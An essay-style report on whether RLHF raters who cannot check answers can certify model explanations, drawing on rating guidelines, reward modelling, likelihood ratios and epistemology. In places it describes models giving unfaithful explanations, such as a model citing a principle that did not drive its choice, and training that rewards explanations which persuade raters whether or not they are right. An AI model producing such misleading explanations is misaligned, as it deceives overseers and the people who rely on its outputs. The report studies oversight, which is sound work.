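# Whether human raters can certify model-written explanations they cannot verify

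## What raters are asked to do, and what it would mean to certify an explanation

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, pay people to rate what the models write. The companies use the ratings to train the models and to compare versions. Much of the rated text is explanation, in which a model gives reasons for its answer or describes how it reached it. Raters often cannot check whether the answer is right or the reasons hold, but they score the text anyway, and other people treat the score as a sign of quality. Whether the score can be used that way depends on what it is supposed to show.

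A rater whose chemistry ended with secondary school might be shown a question from JEE-Advanced, the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (Arora, Singh and Mausam, 2023) includes it among 515 problems chosen to be hard for AI models. The question lists eight compounds (N₂O₃, N₂O₅, P₄O₆, P₄O₇, H₄P₂O₅, H₅P₃O₁₀, H₂S₂O₃ and H₂S₂O₅) and asks how many have at least one bridging oxo group, meaning an oxygen atom that joins two of the molecule's central atoms. The model might answer "five" and explain its answer by describing a structure for each compound in turn and counting those with a bridging oxo group. The rater knows what a bond is and can follow every sentence.

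The right answer is six, according to the worked solution in *pBlock ElementsII 1 Question 51* on SATHEE, IIT Kanpur's exam-preparation site. The difficulty is the first compound, N₂O₃, which is a mixture of two structures, only one of which has the bridge. An explanation that describes only the other structure, in which the two nitrogen atoms bond directly, reaches five without a visible error, and nothing in school chemistry would alert the rater to the omission.

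Some raters are asked to judge material they cannot verify. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately recruited school-leavers who knew enough to follow an explanation of a JEE-Advanced answer but not enough to check it. Android Authority, citing a December 2024 TechCrunch report, wrote that contractors rating Google's Gemini had been newly instructed not to skip specialist questions and to rate the parts they understood.

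### The instructions, and what happens to the ratings

Companies rarely publish their rating instructions, but NVIDIA has. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 human comparisons of model responses, along with the guidelines the raters were given. A rater scores each of two responses from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. A 5 for correctness means the response is completely correct, with nothing false or misleading. The rater then says which response is better and by how much, on a scale from −3 to 3, and writes a short justification. Raters may use a search engine but no AI tools, and those who rate science questions must hold a relevant degree. They may skip a task for several reasons, such as when it requires programming or fluency in another language, but the listed reasons do not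 include being unable to check a claim.

Practice varies. In the project behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), raters could consult search engines and leading AI models, and the team discarded any pair of responses that a rater could not decide between, so unsure raters did not have to guess. Consulting another model helps less than it seems to, however, because it improves a rating only where the model consulted is right and the model being rated is wrong.

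Our rater lacks the degree that instructions like NVIDIA's require, but can follow the rest of them by reading both responses, searching for the compounds, ticking the boxes, and writing the justification. We can call this procedural compliance. It concerns how the rater does the task, and does not by itself ensure that what the rater approves is true.

The ratings are then used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps.

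1. Rating. People rank or score different outputs of a model by some criterion, such as helpfulness.
2. Aggregation. Where several people have rated the same output, the developers merge their judgments into one.
3. Reward model. The developers train a second model to predict the merged ratings. It can then score any output, including outputs that no person has read.
4. Training. The developers adjust the original model so that it more often produces outputs which the reward model scores highly.

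Combining ratings can erase dissent. Wang and colleagues had three to five people rate each pair. They kept the three closest ratings, discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average. If four raters give 2, 2, 1 and −2, this method drops the −2, averages the rest to 1.67, and records the pair as a 2. It does so even if the fourth rater was the only one who knew about the second structure of N₂O₃.

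In the third step the usual method gives each response $A$ a number $r(A)$ and sets the predicted chance that raters prefer $A$ to $B$ at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the ratings as well as possible. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so correctness can influence the reward model only through the ratings or through what the model learned before this training. Some newer methods skip the last two steps and train directly on the comparisons, but correctness can still influence the result only in these two ways.

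In the first step, the explanation is part of what the rater scores, and for a rater who cannot verify the answer, it is also most of the evidence. In the last step, the model learns to write explanations like those that scored well, so training rewards whatever swayed the raters. Developers can avoid this where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and competitive programming, and they increasingly do without human ratings there. Wang and colleagues point out that human feedback remains important where nobody can easily verify a response. Some of these tasks, such as story-writing, have no right answers, but many of the others do, and raters working on them are normally in the school-leaver's position.

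### What a high score might mean

Suppose the rater gives the bridging-oxo response a 5 for correctness. Someone who sees the score may take it to mean that the answer is right, that the premises are true and support the answer, or that the explanation is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the model's answer.

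A response can have any one of these virtues and lack the others. Arora and colleagues reproduce an output from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on whether the bromine atom in BrF₅ has two lone pairs of electrons. According to the output, bromine has seven valence electrons and its five bonds with fluorine use ten, leaving minus three, "which is not possible", so the atom does not have two lone pairs. That conclusion is true, so a rater who looked up only the conclusion would miss the error in the argument. Bromine contributes only one electron to each bond and keeps two, which form a single lone pair.

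Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model may also get an answer wrong and faithfully report the bad reasoning behind it. If the model really did overlook the second structure of N₂O₃, an explanation that omits it accurately reflects the model's mistaken reasoning.

The reverse case is harder to catch. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. The model chose to stay on course, citing the principle that one should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. The principle is respectable, and a reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt that it explained the choice.

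A second question exposed the explanation, and Mayne and colleagues built their measure of faithfulness on that idea. They had other models predict how a given model would answer a slightly altered question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a normalized gain of 30%. Across 18 models the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations carried information about the models' behaviour. But between 5% and 15% of them were misleading enough that all five predictor models got the altered case wrong.

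Other tests of faithfulness rest on other assumptions, and their results can differ across tasks and models, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. A rater who sees only one answer and one explanation cannot run any of these tests. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Their claim is slightly too strong, since a rater can notice when an explanation supports a different answer from the one given, but it seems right when there is no such obvious mistake.

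The rater can judge an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it seems. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls an explanation plausible if its audience finds it logical and coherent, whether or not it is correct or reflects the model's reasoning. Plausibility therefore depends on the audience. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may persuade a layperson while a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed. Similarly, an inorganic chemist would find the bridging-oxo explanation implausible, although the answer, the reasons and the computation inside the model would be unchanged. Because plausibility can change when only the reader changes, it cannot be the same as the correctness of the answer, the soundness of the reasons or the faithfulness of the account.

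Plausibility could still be a sign of correctness. If wrong answers tended to come with clumsy explanations, a rater who judged by plausibility alone would do fairly well. Experiments are needed to show how far that holds for current models.

### Truth-conducive explanations and ratings

A good rating should be what philosophers call "truth-conducive". They use the term for justification that makes a belief likely to be true, but they disagree about what "likely" means. Long, in *Epistemic Justification*, describes two main camps. Internalists typically mean that the belief is probably true given the evidence in the person's mind, while externalists typically mean that beliefs with this kind of backing are in fact true more often than false. If two equally careful raters read equally convincing explanations, one set from a reliable model and the other from a model that is usually wrong, an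 internalist would consider them equally justified in what they approve, and an externalist would not. People who rely on the ratings from a distance need the externalist's kind of likelihood, because the rater's mistakes affect them however careful the rater was.

In this report, an explanation is truth-conducive if readers judge the answer more accurately with it than without it. A rating is truth-conducive if a high rating raises the probability that the answer is right. Both definitions are comparative because "more often true than false" is too weak a standard. A rater who approves everything meets it whenever the model is right more than half the time.

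Neither requires faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that "explains" its decisions by highlighting random content words in the input when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the decisions with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others. They would make better decisions but learn nothing true about how the system works.

The two definitions also don't always agree. An explanation that sets out its steps so clearly that the reader catches the error has helped the reader, but it will get a low score. For certification, the score is what counts. People who rely on an approved explanation usually end up believing its answer, so approved explanations lead them to the truth about as often as approved answers are right. Raters should therefore be judged on whether their approval separates right answers from wrong ones.

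One number captures this, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{answer right})}{P(\text{accept} \mid \text{answer wrong})}$$

The lower term is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that raters judge correct. Suppose 70 of a model's 100 answers are right, and raters accept 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
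|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| All answers | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The rater accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted answer is right are the odds before rating times this ratio, or 70/30 × 1.5 = 3.5. Out of 100 answers, the rater accepts 63 right ones and 18 wrong ones. So 78% of accepted answers are right, against 70% of all answers, which makes acceptance only weak evidence that an answer is right. A rater who accepts everything has a ratio of 1 and certifies nothing, even though 70% of the answers they accept are right.

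The false acceptance rate, 60% here, differs from the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 18 in 81, or 22%. Palod and colleagues call this share "false trust". They note that with a nearly perfect model it stays low even for people who trust every answer, so they showed each participant equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

The likelihood ratio does not rise just because the model is usually right. If the model were right on only 30 of 100 harder questions and the acceptance rates stayed the same, raters would accept 27 right answers and 42 wrong ones. Most of the answers they approved would be wrong, but the ratio would still be 1.5. (The acceptance rates would probably change on harder questions too, perhaps for the worse.) For the model that is right 70% of the time, a hospital or school that wanted 95% of approved answers to be right would need a ratio of about 8.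 Raters who accept 90% of right answers could then accept no more than 11% of wrong ones, compared with 60% in the example.

To fill in the table, someone has to know which answers were right. People who collect ratings on answers nobody has checked see only the bottom row, 81 acceptances and 19 rejections. A rater who accepted 81% of right answers and 81% of wrong ones would produce the same row, with a ratio of 1. Can a rater who follows every instruction but cannot verify the answers achieve a ratio well above 1, and how would anyone know?

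## Whether following a procedure justifies trust in the result

A rater who has read both responses, searched for the compounds and written the justification has done everything the job requires. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether that kind of diligence justifies a belief. Some hold that a belief is justified if the person broke no intellectual duty in forming it. Others hold that it must come from a process that usually produces true beliefs, however dutiful the person was. The American philosopher William Alston examined the duty-based view in two papers in the 1980s and concluded that people can do everything anyone could reasonably expect of them and still believe things on very bad grounds. If he is right, the fact that a rater followed the procedure is not enough to justify trusting their approval.

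### Justification as freedom from blame

Alston (1985), in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, compares justified belief to justified conduct. An employee's taxi fares on a work trip are justified if they break none of the employer's rules, even if the employee didn't have to take a taxi. On the duty-based, or "deontological", view, a belief is likewise justified if the person violates no intellectual duty in holding it. These duties serve the aim of having many true beliefs and few false ones. A typical example is the duty not to believe something without adequate evidence.

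Whether someone has met a duty depends on how we state it. Alston distinguishes four ways, or "modes".

| Mode | A host who ought to make a guest feel welcome succeeds if | A person who ought to have adequate evidence succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | the guest feels welcome | the evidence really is adequate |
| Subjective | the host did what they thought would work | they think the evidence is adequate |
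| Cognitive | the host did what they had good reason to think would work | they have good reason to think the evidence is adequate |
| Motivational | the host did it in order to make the guest welcome | they hold the belief because of that evidence |

Alston rejects the subjective mode for beliefs, since a person who trusts a baseless rumour may think it excellent evidence. He finds that the cognitive mode fits blame best, since nobody can fairly blame you for relying on evidence you had good reason to think adequate. Mattey's *Justification*, a set of lecture notes on Alston's paper, gives the example of someone taken in by an elaborate hoax.

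Rating instructions mix these modes. NVIDIA's guidelines set an objective standard for correctness, defining a 5 as a completely correct response. The school-leaver who gives the bridging-oxo explanation a 5 fails to meet that standard, because the answer is wrong. But the rater read carefully, searched, found no sign of a mistake and gave reasons, so in the cognitive mode they may well be blameless. A supervisor can see whether the rater took those steps, but would have to find out the answer to know whether the 5 was correct. So if a company reports that its raters followed the guidelines but hasn't checked the answers, it can only be reporting on the steps.

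### Duties to influence what one believes

People generally have a duty to do something only if they can do it, and in "The Deontological Conception of Epistemic Justification" (1988), Alston doubts that they can choose what to believe. Someone who sees a car coming down the street can't decide to believe it isn't there. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a Harvard course handout on Alston's paper, lists three kinds of control: what we can simply do, such as raising an arm; what we can do at once by doing something else, such as opening a door; and what we can bring about over a long period, such as losing weight. Alston argues that we have too little of any of these kinds of control over our beliefs. Even people who read selectively and keep company only with believers seldom acquire the belief they want.

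Alston considers some apparent exceptions, such as a general who must position troops without knowing where the enemy is. Alston thinks the general is choosing a working assumption to act on, rather than deciding what to believe.

A rating is more like the general's assumption than like a belief, because the rater chooses which number to enter. Raters can withhold a 5 even from an explanation they find convincing, at least where the instructions leave room for doubt. So they can have duties about their scores even if nobody has duties to believe, though this doesn't settle what those duties are. Alston's argument about voluntary control therefore mostly doesn't apply to ratings, but he has another argument that doesn't depend on voluntary control.

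Alston first revises the duty-based view to say that we can influence our beliefs even if we can't choose them, just as we can't choose to be healthy but can exercise, and can be to blame for poor health if we never did. We can work on a particular question, for example by checking whether we have considered all the relevant evidence or by getting a second opinion. We can also change our habits, for example by training ourselves to be more critical of gossip or less deferential to authority. On the revised view, a belief is unjustified if we hold it only because we neglected our duties to do such things, and fulfilling them would have given us better habits or contrary evidence. Otherwise it is justified.

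Much of a rater's job consists of activities like these. Raters search for the compounds and compare two responses to help answer the particular question, and the training and qualification requirements are meant to give them good habits. A rater who complies with all these requirements comes close to being justified in the repaired sense.

### How a blameless person can have bad grounds

Alston thinks even this version fails because it "does not hook up in the right way" with grounds that make a belief likely to be true.

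1. A belief is justified, in the sense that matters for knowledge, only if the person has grounds that make it likely to be true.
2. A person's intellectual duties extend only to what others could reasonably expect of them.
3. Some people do all of this and still have very bad grounds, because nothing they could reasonably have done would have given them better ones.
4. These people have neglected no duty, so the duty-based view counts their beliefs as justified.
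5. By step 1 their beliefs are not justified, so doing one's duty is not enough.

Conversely, a rater can have good grounds for a judgment without following the procedure. An inorganic chemist who ignores the instructions and relies on memory to mark the bridging-oxo answer wrong has neglected a duty but has excellent grounds for the judgment.

Alston gives several examples for step 3. He was writing about believers in general, so the comparisons with raters below are this report's extension of his argument.

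The closest match is poor training that a person lacks the time or resources to overcome. The school-leaver could learn enough inorganic chemistry to spot the missing structure of N₂O₃, but no employer could reasonably expect that for one question. Alston's 1988 paper also includes beliefs that would take a long time to scrutinize, so some experts qualify too. A chemist with ten minutes for each response may know how to check eight structures but not have time to check them all.

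Fewer raters are held back by limited cognitive power. Alston's example is a student who reads John Locke's *Essay* and concludes that one person's opinion is as good as another's, a mistake that no amount of effort could correct. Study would cure the school-leaver's ignorance, so Alston's student is a better model for a rater faced with an argument too long or difficult for any human to follow.

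His example of cultural isolation is a person raised in a community where everyone accepts, without question, traditions about events too distant for anyone to investigate. A rater with a search engine is much less isolated, but searching can still mislead. If the school-leaver looks up N₂O₃ and finds a page that shows only the structure with the nitrogen–nitrogen bond, the search will seem to confirm the explanation. Raters who never learn which of their approved answers were wrong are also rarely prompted to doubt their own judgment.

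Finally, some people can't resist a persuasive speaker. Raters may be in a similar position, since training rewards a model for explanations like those that convinced earlier raters. But this inability excuses a rater's score less than it excuses a belief, because a rater who can't help being convinced can often still enter a lower score or say that they couldn't check.

So a rater who follows the procedure can be in the position Alston describes, mainly through lack of training and time. We can't infer from his cases how often such raters approve wrong answers. That rate depends on the items and the raters, so it has to be measured.

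### Replies on behalf of duty

The philosopher Hamid Vahid accuses Alston of begging the question, because step 1 assumes that justification must be tied to truth, which a defender of the duty-based view need not grant. Without this assumption, Vahid argues, the cases show at most that doing one's duty is not the same as having truth-conducive grounds. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* makes the same objection and adds that even someone who thinks truth is all that ultimately matters can judge blame by another standard. Similarly, utilitarians rarely hold that people are to blame for every act that fails to promote happiness.

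Vahid suggests there may be room for more than one kind of justification. *The Composite Nature of Epistemic Justification* instead proposes that justification is a single status with several parts, on the ground that permissibility, goodness and blamelessness each run into problems when used to account for all of it.

Vahid's objection has force against Alston's claim about what "justified" means, but it should do little to reassure anyone who relies on ratings. Raters accept just as many wrong answers whether or not being blameless makes them justified. A hospital that uses ratings to choose a model wants right answers, so it needs the ratings to be linked to truth even if that link isn't part of the definition of justification.

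Another philosopher, Rik Peels, thinks the duty-based view is stronger than its reputation suggests. He argues that it reflects a concern for having true beliefs and avoiding false ones, that it treats beliefs much as we treat actions, and that responsible belief may well be necessary for knowledge. But even if it is necessary, someone can believe responsibly without having knowledge. The Evangelical Philosophical Society's summary of his book *Responsible Belief* lists force, ignorance and luck as excuses, and describes responsible belief as "radically subjective". A rater who had no way of knowing about the second structure of N₂O₃ would presumably be excused by ignorance. That excuse matters to an employer deciding whether to reprimand the rater, but it is not a reason to believe the answer.

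Nikolaj Nottelmann's reassessment is less favourable to duty. He argues that Alston's formulation needs revising, but he rejects the revised version too. In his view, defining justification as permissible belief doesn't solve the problems, and defining it as blameless belief does better but still fails. His argument still allows that people can be to blame for what they believe, but that doesn't make blamelessness the same as justification.

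Lockie (2015), in *Perspectivism, deontologism and epistemic poverty*, uses the term "epistemic poverty objection" for the objection that people can be blameless and still have bad grounds for their beliefs. In *Response to Elqayam, Nottelmann, Peels and Vahid* (2016), he denies that sincere effort is an easy standard, comparing it to staying vigilant through a long watch, which most people can do but many don't. This is a good defence of compliance as an achievement, and it fits the work of reading two long technical answers with full attention. But Lockie also separates the theory of justified belief from the theory of knowledge, and accepts that meeting a demanding inner standard doesn't guarantee a connection to objective truth.

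### Reliable processes

According to reliabilism, in the version developed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck. Likewise, one correct rating is little evidence that the next will be correct unless we know what sort of process produced the first.

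If a rater accepts everything that a usually correct model writes, believing whatever the rater accepts is a fairly reliable process, but only because the model is reliable. Certification depends on how much reliability the rater adds, not on how reliable the whole process is.

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations, which run through far too many steps for anyone to check. They distinguish between a person who doesn't know the steps that support a result because they have no access to them, and one who has access but can't check them all in the time available. An explanation gives the school-leaver access to every sentence of the argument, but even a shorter or clearer one wouldn't give them the means to check what the sentences claim about N₂O₃.

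Durán and Formanek's theory, computational reliabilism, holds that researchers can justifiably believe a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, even though nobody can follow all its steps. Goldman's version of reliabilism requires only that a process be reliable, but Durán and Formanek also require reasons for thinking it is, because apparent reliability can rest on something unreliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from randomly placed households, and if the random-number generator is faulty, researchers can't trust the results. Each reason needs support of its own, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends.

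The demand for reasons is appropriate for certification. Alston warns against confusing being justified with showing that one is. A rater might be a very good judge of chemistry without anyone, including the rater, having evidence of it. Under Goldman's theory, the rater's beliefs could still be justified, but other people couldn't treat the ratings as good evidence until someone had shown how reliable they were.

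Durán and Formanek name four sources of such evidence:

- verification and validation
- robustness, meaning whether different models give the same result
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge

Verification means checking whether a program correctly implements its mathematical model. Validation means checking whether the program's results match the world, usually by comparing them with measurements. A program can pass verification and still give false results if the mathematical model is wrong.

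Procedural compliance corresponds to verification, since it shows only that the raters carried out their instructions. Validation would require comparing their scores with independently established answers, however thoroughly compliance had been checked.

Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing populations linked by travel. Because the models are built so differently, agreement between them suggests that a result isn't an artefact of either one. Companies often collect several ratings of the same response, which might seem to provide a similar check, but five school-leavers with the same gap in their knowledge of chemistry are more like five runs of one model. How much their agreement is worth is partly a mathematical question. To establish a history of successes, someone must find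 out which ratings were right. A chemist or psychologist might judge the rating instructions sensible, but Durán and Formanek regard expert opinion alone as weak support because it can be idiosyncratic.

### Reliable for whom, and reliable enough for what

Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that computational reliabilism is wrong to look for reliability in the machine alone, because people's beliefs also depend on how they interpret its output. If a rescue robot displays "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore lead to reliable beliefs in one user and unreliable beliefs in another.

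The reliability of a rating procedure depends on who is using it and what they are rating, so a claim that a procedure is reliable is incomplete without both. The same instructions might produce a high likelihood ratio when a chemist follows them and a ratio near 1 when a school-leaver does.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that higher stakes require greater reliability. They draw on "pragmatic encroachment", the philosophical thesis that whether a person knows something depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. If missing a bank deposit would mean a small fine, remembering that the bank usually opens on Saturday may be enough for you to know that it will, but if missing it would be disastrous, you may need to check first. The thesis is controversial, but users of ratings can set stricter thresholds without accepting it. For the model that is right 70% of the time, requiring 99% of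 approved answers to be right, rather than 95%, raises the necessary likelihood ratio from about 8 to about 42. Raters who accept 90% of right answers could then accept only about 2% of wrong ones.

Most people can't assess such systems themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want this done by independent institutions that work to recognized standards and are under continuing scrutiny. These certifiers would need a description of the system's main components, the problems its developers foresee, and the measures taken against them. They might also run something like clinical trials, and they would have to examine how people use the system as well as how it performs. For one robot that maps radiation, they would check whether police officers understand that the map works only for radiation from solid objects. A rater who sees one response, or a pair, has none of this information. In Schmidt and Blatt's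 scheme, the rater would be part of what the certifier examines.

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* raises a different objection. It argues that people tend to accept machine learning on the implicit ground that it is reliable, but that some uses also need moral justification. It proposes surrounding the outputs with robust human processes, which it calls a moral "wrapper". A patient might reasonably want a person to be answerable for a decision even if a machine makes fewer mistakes. Human review can provide that accountability, but this doesn't make it evidence that the decision is correct. If the reviewers can't tell right answers from wrong ones, their presence may even mislead patients about what has been checked.

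### The argument for trusting compliant ratings

We can now state the best case for relying on a rater who couldn't verify the answer:

1. The rater followed procedure P.
2. P is reliable for items of this kind, when raters of this kind follow it.
3. So we should trust the rating.

Following a procedure can justify trust in the result when the procedure has a record of accuracy. We rely on this reasoning whenever we accept a blood count from a technician who couldn't explain the chemistry of the test. If earlier studies measured the test's accuracy when technicians followed the protocol, we can learn little from their figures about a technician who skipped half of it. Compliance lets us apply the record of past results to the new case, but it can't replace that record.

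Trust in the result depends on the premise that the procedure is reliable, and its reliability can change with the model's mistakes even when compliance stays the same. Suppose the same raters follow the same instructions on two sets of 100 answers, and a supervisor who watches all of the work finds them equally compliant on both. Each set contains 70 right answers, of which the raters accept 63. In the first set the mistakes are clumsy, such as an explanation that argues for six and concludes five, and the raters accept 3 of the 30 wrong answers. In the second the mistakes are omissions, like the missing structure of N₂O₃, and the raters accept 27 of the 30. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is 9 in the first set and 1 in the second, where acceptance is no evidence that an answer is right.

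If a 5 means "completely correct", then raters who follow the instructions give 5s only to correct responses, so their compliance guarantees by definition that the responses they rate 5 are correct. This is compliance in Alston's objective mode, and to know that the raters had achieved it, we'd first have to know that those responses were correct, which is what we wanted to learn from the ratings. If compliance instead means taking the required steps with care, we can observe it, but it doesn't guarantee that the responses they rate 5 are correct. The argument from compliance to reliability seems to work only if it switches from one meaning to the other.

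Evidence that the procedure is reliable must therefore come from something other than records that raters followed it, and it must cover the kind of question on which they will be trusted. Raters might do well on school chemistry as a whole and badly on compounds with more than one structure. A company that tested them on a broad sample would see a good average score and could go on trusting them on the questions where they fail. The problem is worse for answers that nobody can readily verify, because the company will have to test its raters mostly on other answers.

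### When the procedure is itself a check

In an important class of cases, following the procedure does seem to be enough. Suppose a model answers that 738,216 is divisible by 9. The rater's instructions are to add the digits and accept the answer only if the sum is divisible by 9. The digits add up to 27, so the rater accepts. Even a rater who doesn't know why the test works will never accept a wrong answer if they do the arithmetic correctly.

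Trusting the digit-sum test for division by 9 still depends on the test being reliable, and a short proof shows that it is. Dividing 10, 100, 1,000 or any higher power of 10 by 9 leaves a remainder of 1, so a number and the sum of its digits always leave the same remainder. The proof covers every whole number, so the rater only has to do the steps correctly. A rater who does so has established the answer without relying on the model's explanation, so this is no longer a case where the rater cannot verify it.

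Even an exact test of an answer may not test the explanation given for it. A model might explain that 738,216 is divisible by 9 because its last three digits, 216, form a number divisible by 9. That rule is false, since 1,216 also ends in 216 but is not divisible by 9. Adding the digits of 738,216 confirms the answer but does not check the model's reasoning, so it does not justify a rater in approving the explanation.

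When a test can pass wrong answers, the value of a pass depends on which mistakes the model makes. For example, an old check on multiplication compares remainders on division by 9. The correct product of 83 and 97 is 8,051, but 8,501 also passes because it has the same digits. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine possible remainders, about one in nine would pass, so a correct answer would be about nine times as likely to pass as a wrong one (a likelihood ratio of 9). But if the model's only mistake were to swap digits, every wrong answer would pass. The ratio would then be 1, and a pass would be no evidence that the answer was correct, however carefully the rater did the arithmetic.

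The bridging-oxo question could have a real check as well. The instructions might tell the rater to look up each of the eight compounds in a specified reference work, note every structure listed, and count the compounds with at least one structure that has the bridge. If the reference work were complete, the school-leaver could get the correct answer, six, without knowing any more chemistry. Letting the rater use a search engine is a much weaker check, because the rater doesn't know to look for a second structure. Only someone who does know can write the better instructions, and there may be no such person for a question that no expert can answer yet.

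## What raters owe, and what kind of reason a rating gives

When a rater gives the bridging-oxo explanation a 5 for correctness, people who will never meet the rater learn that someone judged it completely correct, and they may act on that. In this respect, giving a rating is like telling others that something is true. Philosophers have asked what a speaker needs before making such a claim, and how listeners who can't check it should decide whether to believe it. Both questions apply to a rater, who listens to the model and speaks to everyone who uses the score.

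### What a rater needs before saying "this is correct"

The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the best-known view of assertion, that people should assert only what they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* gives some evidence from ordinary conversation. "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion, even if the speaker never claimed to know, and a speaker who answers "I think so" has retreated to a weaker claim. If someone asked the school-leaver how they knew that the answer was five, they could say only that the explanation seemed right. They also can't express their doubt by giving a 4, because on a scale of correctness that would mean the response was worse.

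Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, argues that speakers don't have to know that what they say is true. It is enough if they could reasonably believe it. Her evidence includes what she calls selfless assertions. In one, a teacher named Stella believes in creationism on faith but recognizes that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it. She tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella doesn't believe this, so on the usual account of knowledge she doesn't know it, yet she seems to have done nothing wrong in saying it.

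The philosopher John Turri gave similar stories to experimental subjects, who mostly thought that the speakers believed what they said, even when the story stated otherwise. In *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, Tebben replies that these subjects were no longer judging Lackey's case, since Stella's disbelief is part of it. Turri also suggests that Stella is speaking for her school and not for herself. Tebben answers with the case of Bruno, who doesn't speak for any institution. Bruno is depressed and can't help believing that his life will be miserable, but he looks at the evidence, which includes a loving family and a stable job, and tells his wife that he has a happy future.

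A rater would be in Stella's position if they looked up all eight compounds in a complete reference work, counted six with the bridge, and still felt that the model's "five" was right. They could properly mark the answer wrong. A school-leaver persuaded by a fluent explanation has the opposite problem of believing it on little evidence. If Lackey is right about Stella, a rater's sincerity matters less than one might think, but their evidence matters as much as ever. Turri's suggestion wouldn't remove the need for evidence either, because if raters speak for the company that hired them, the company needs the evidence.

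A rater can meet Lackey's standard without helping anyone else. A rater who has learned that a model gets 95% of such questions right can reasonably believe its next answer, and so can properly say that the answer is correct. But the rating adds nothing to the 95% figure.

Perhaps the rater is claiming much less, such as "I followed the instructions and found no mistake". The school-leaver knows that this is true, but other people may take it to mean "somebody checked this". McGlynn (2008) discusses a second norm of Lackey's, that an assertion is improper if the speaker could reasonably expect it to mislead in the context. Lackey uses it to help explain the case of a doctor who has excellent evidence that vaccines don't cause autism, but has come to doubt it since his own child's diagnosis. He normally shouldn't say "there's no link, but I don't believe it". Raters seldom know who will see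 their scores or how those people will interpret them. The company that reports the scores can more easily foresee the misunderstanding.

Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, doubts that assertion has a norm of its own. Assertions are actions, he argues, and we can explain what is wrong with a bad one as we would with any other action. On this view, an unfounded rating of 5 might be wrong because it could lead a hospital to trust an incorrect dose. The rater would still need evidence, but how much would depend on what others were likely to do with the score.

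### When experts pass on what others told them

Hiring qualified raters isn't enough, because experts also repeat things they haven't checked. In a later paper, Lackey describes Matilda, a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda is relying entirely on a competent medical student, who gave her the diagnosis without any details. Lackey thinks Matilda knows the diagnosis but shouldn't assert it as she does, because a specialist should be able to explain it at least partly.

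Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, disagree, because science and medicine couldn't function if experts never passed on each other's results. They describe Sarah, a blood specialist whose laboratory sends her only the conclusion when a test is straightforward, and the underlying data when it isn't. If the laboratory reports a straightforward case of anaemia, Sarah can properly tell the patient.

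Bird and Hills say an expert's further duties come from what someone has asked the expert to do. In one of Lackey's examples, a NASA manager tells a congressional hearing what destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although he knows only what a colleague told him that morning. Bird and Hills say the committee could feel cheated because it had invited him to use his expertise on that question. An engineer who mentioned the same cause in passing at a hearing about nuclear plants would not have cheated anyone.

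The same goes for a chemist a company hires to judge chemistry. If the chemist copies a verdict from a search result, the company hasn't received what it asked for, even if the verdict is right. The company asked the school-leaver only to read carefully and give an opinion, and the school-leaver did so. What a rater owes therefore depends on what the company asks for in its invitation.

Sarah can rely on her laboratory partly because somebody there separates the easy cases from the hard ones. A rating task in which everyone must score everything has no such step.

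### Depending on people who know more

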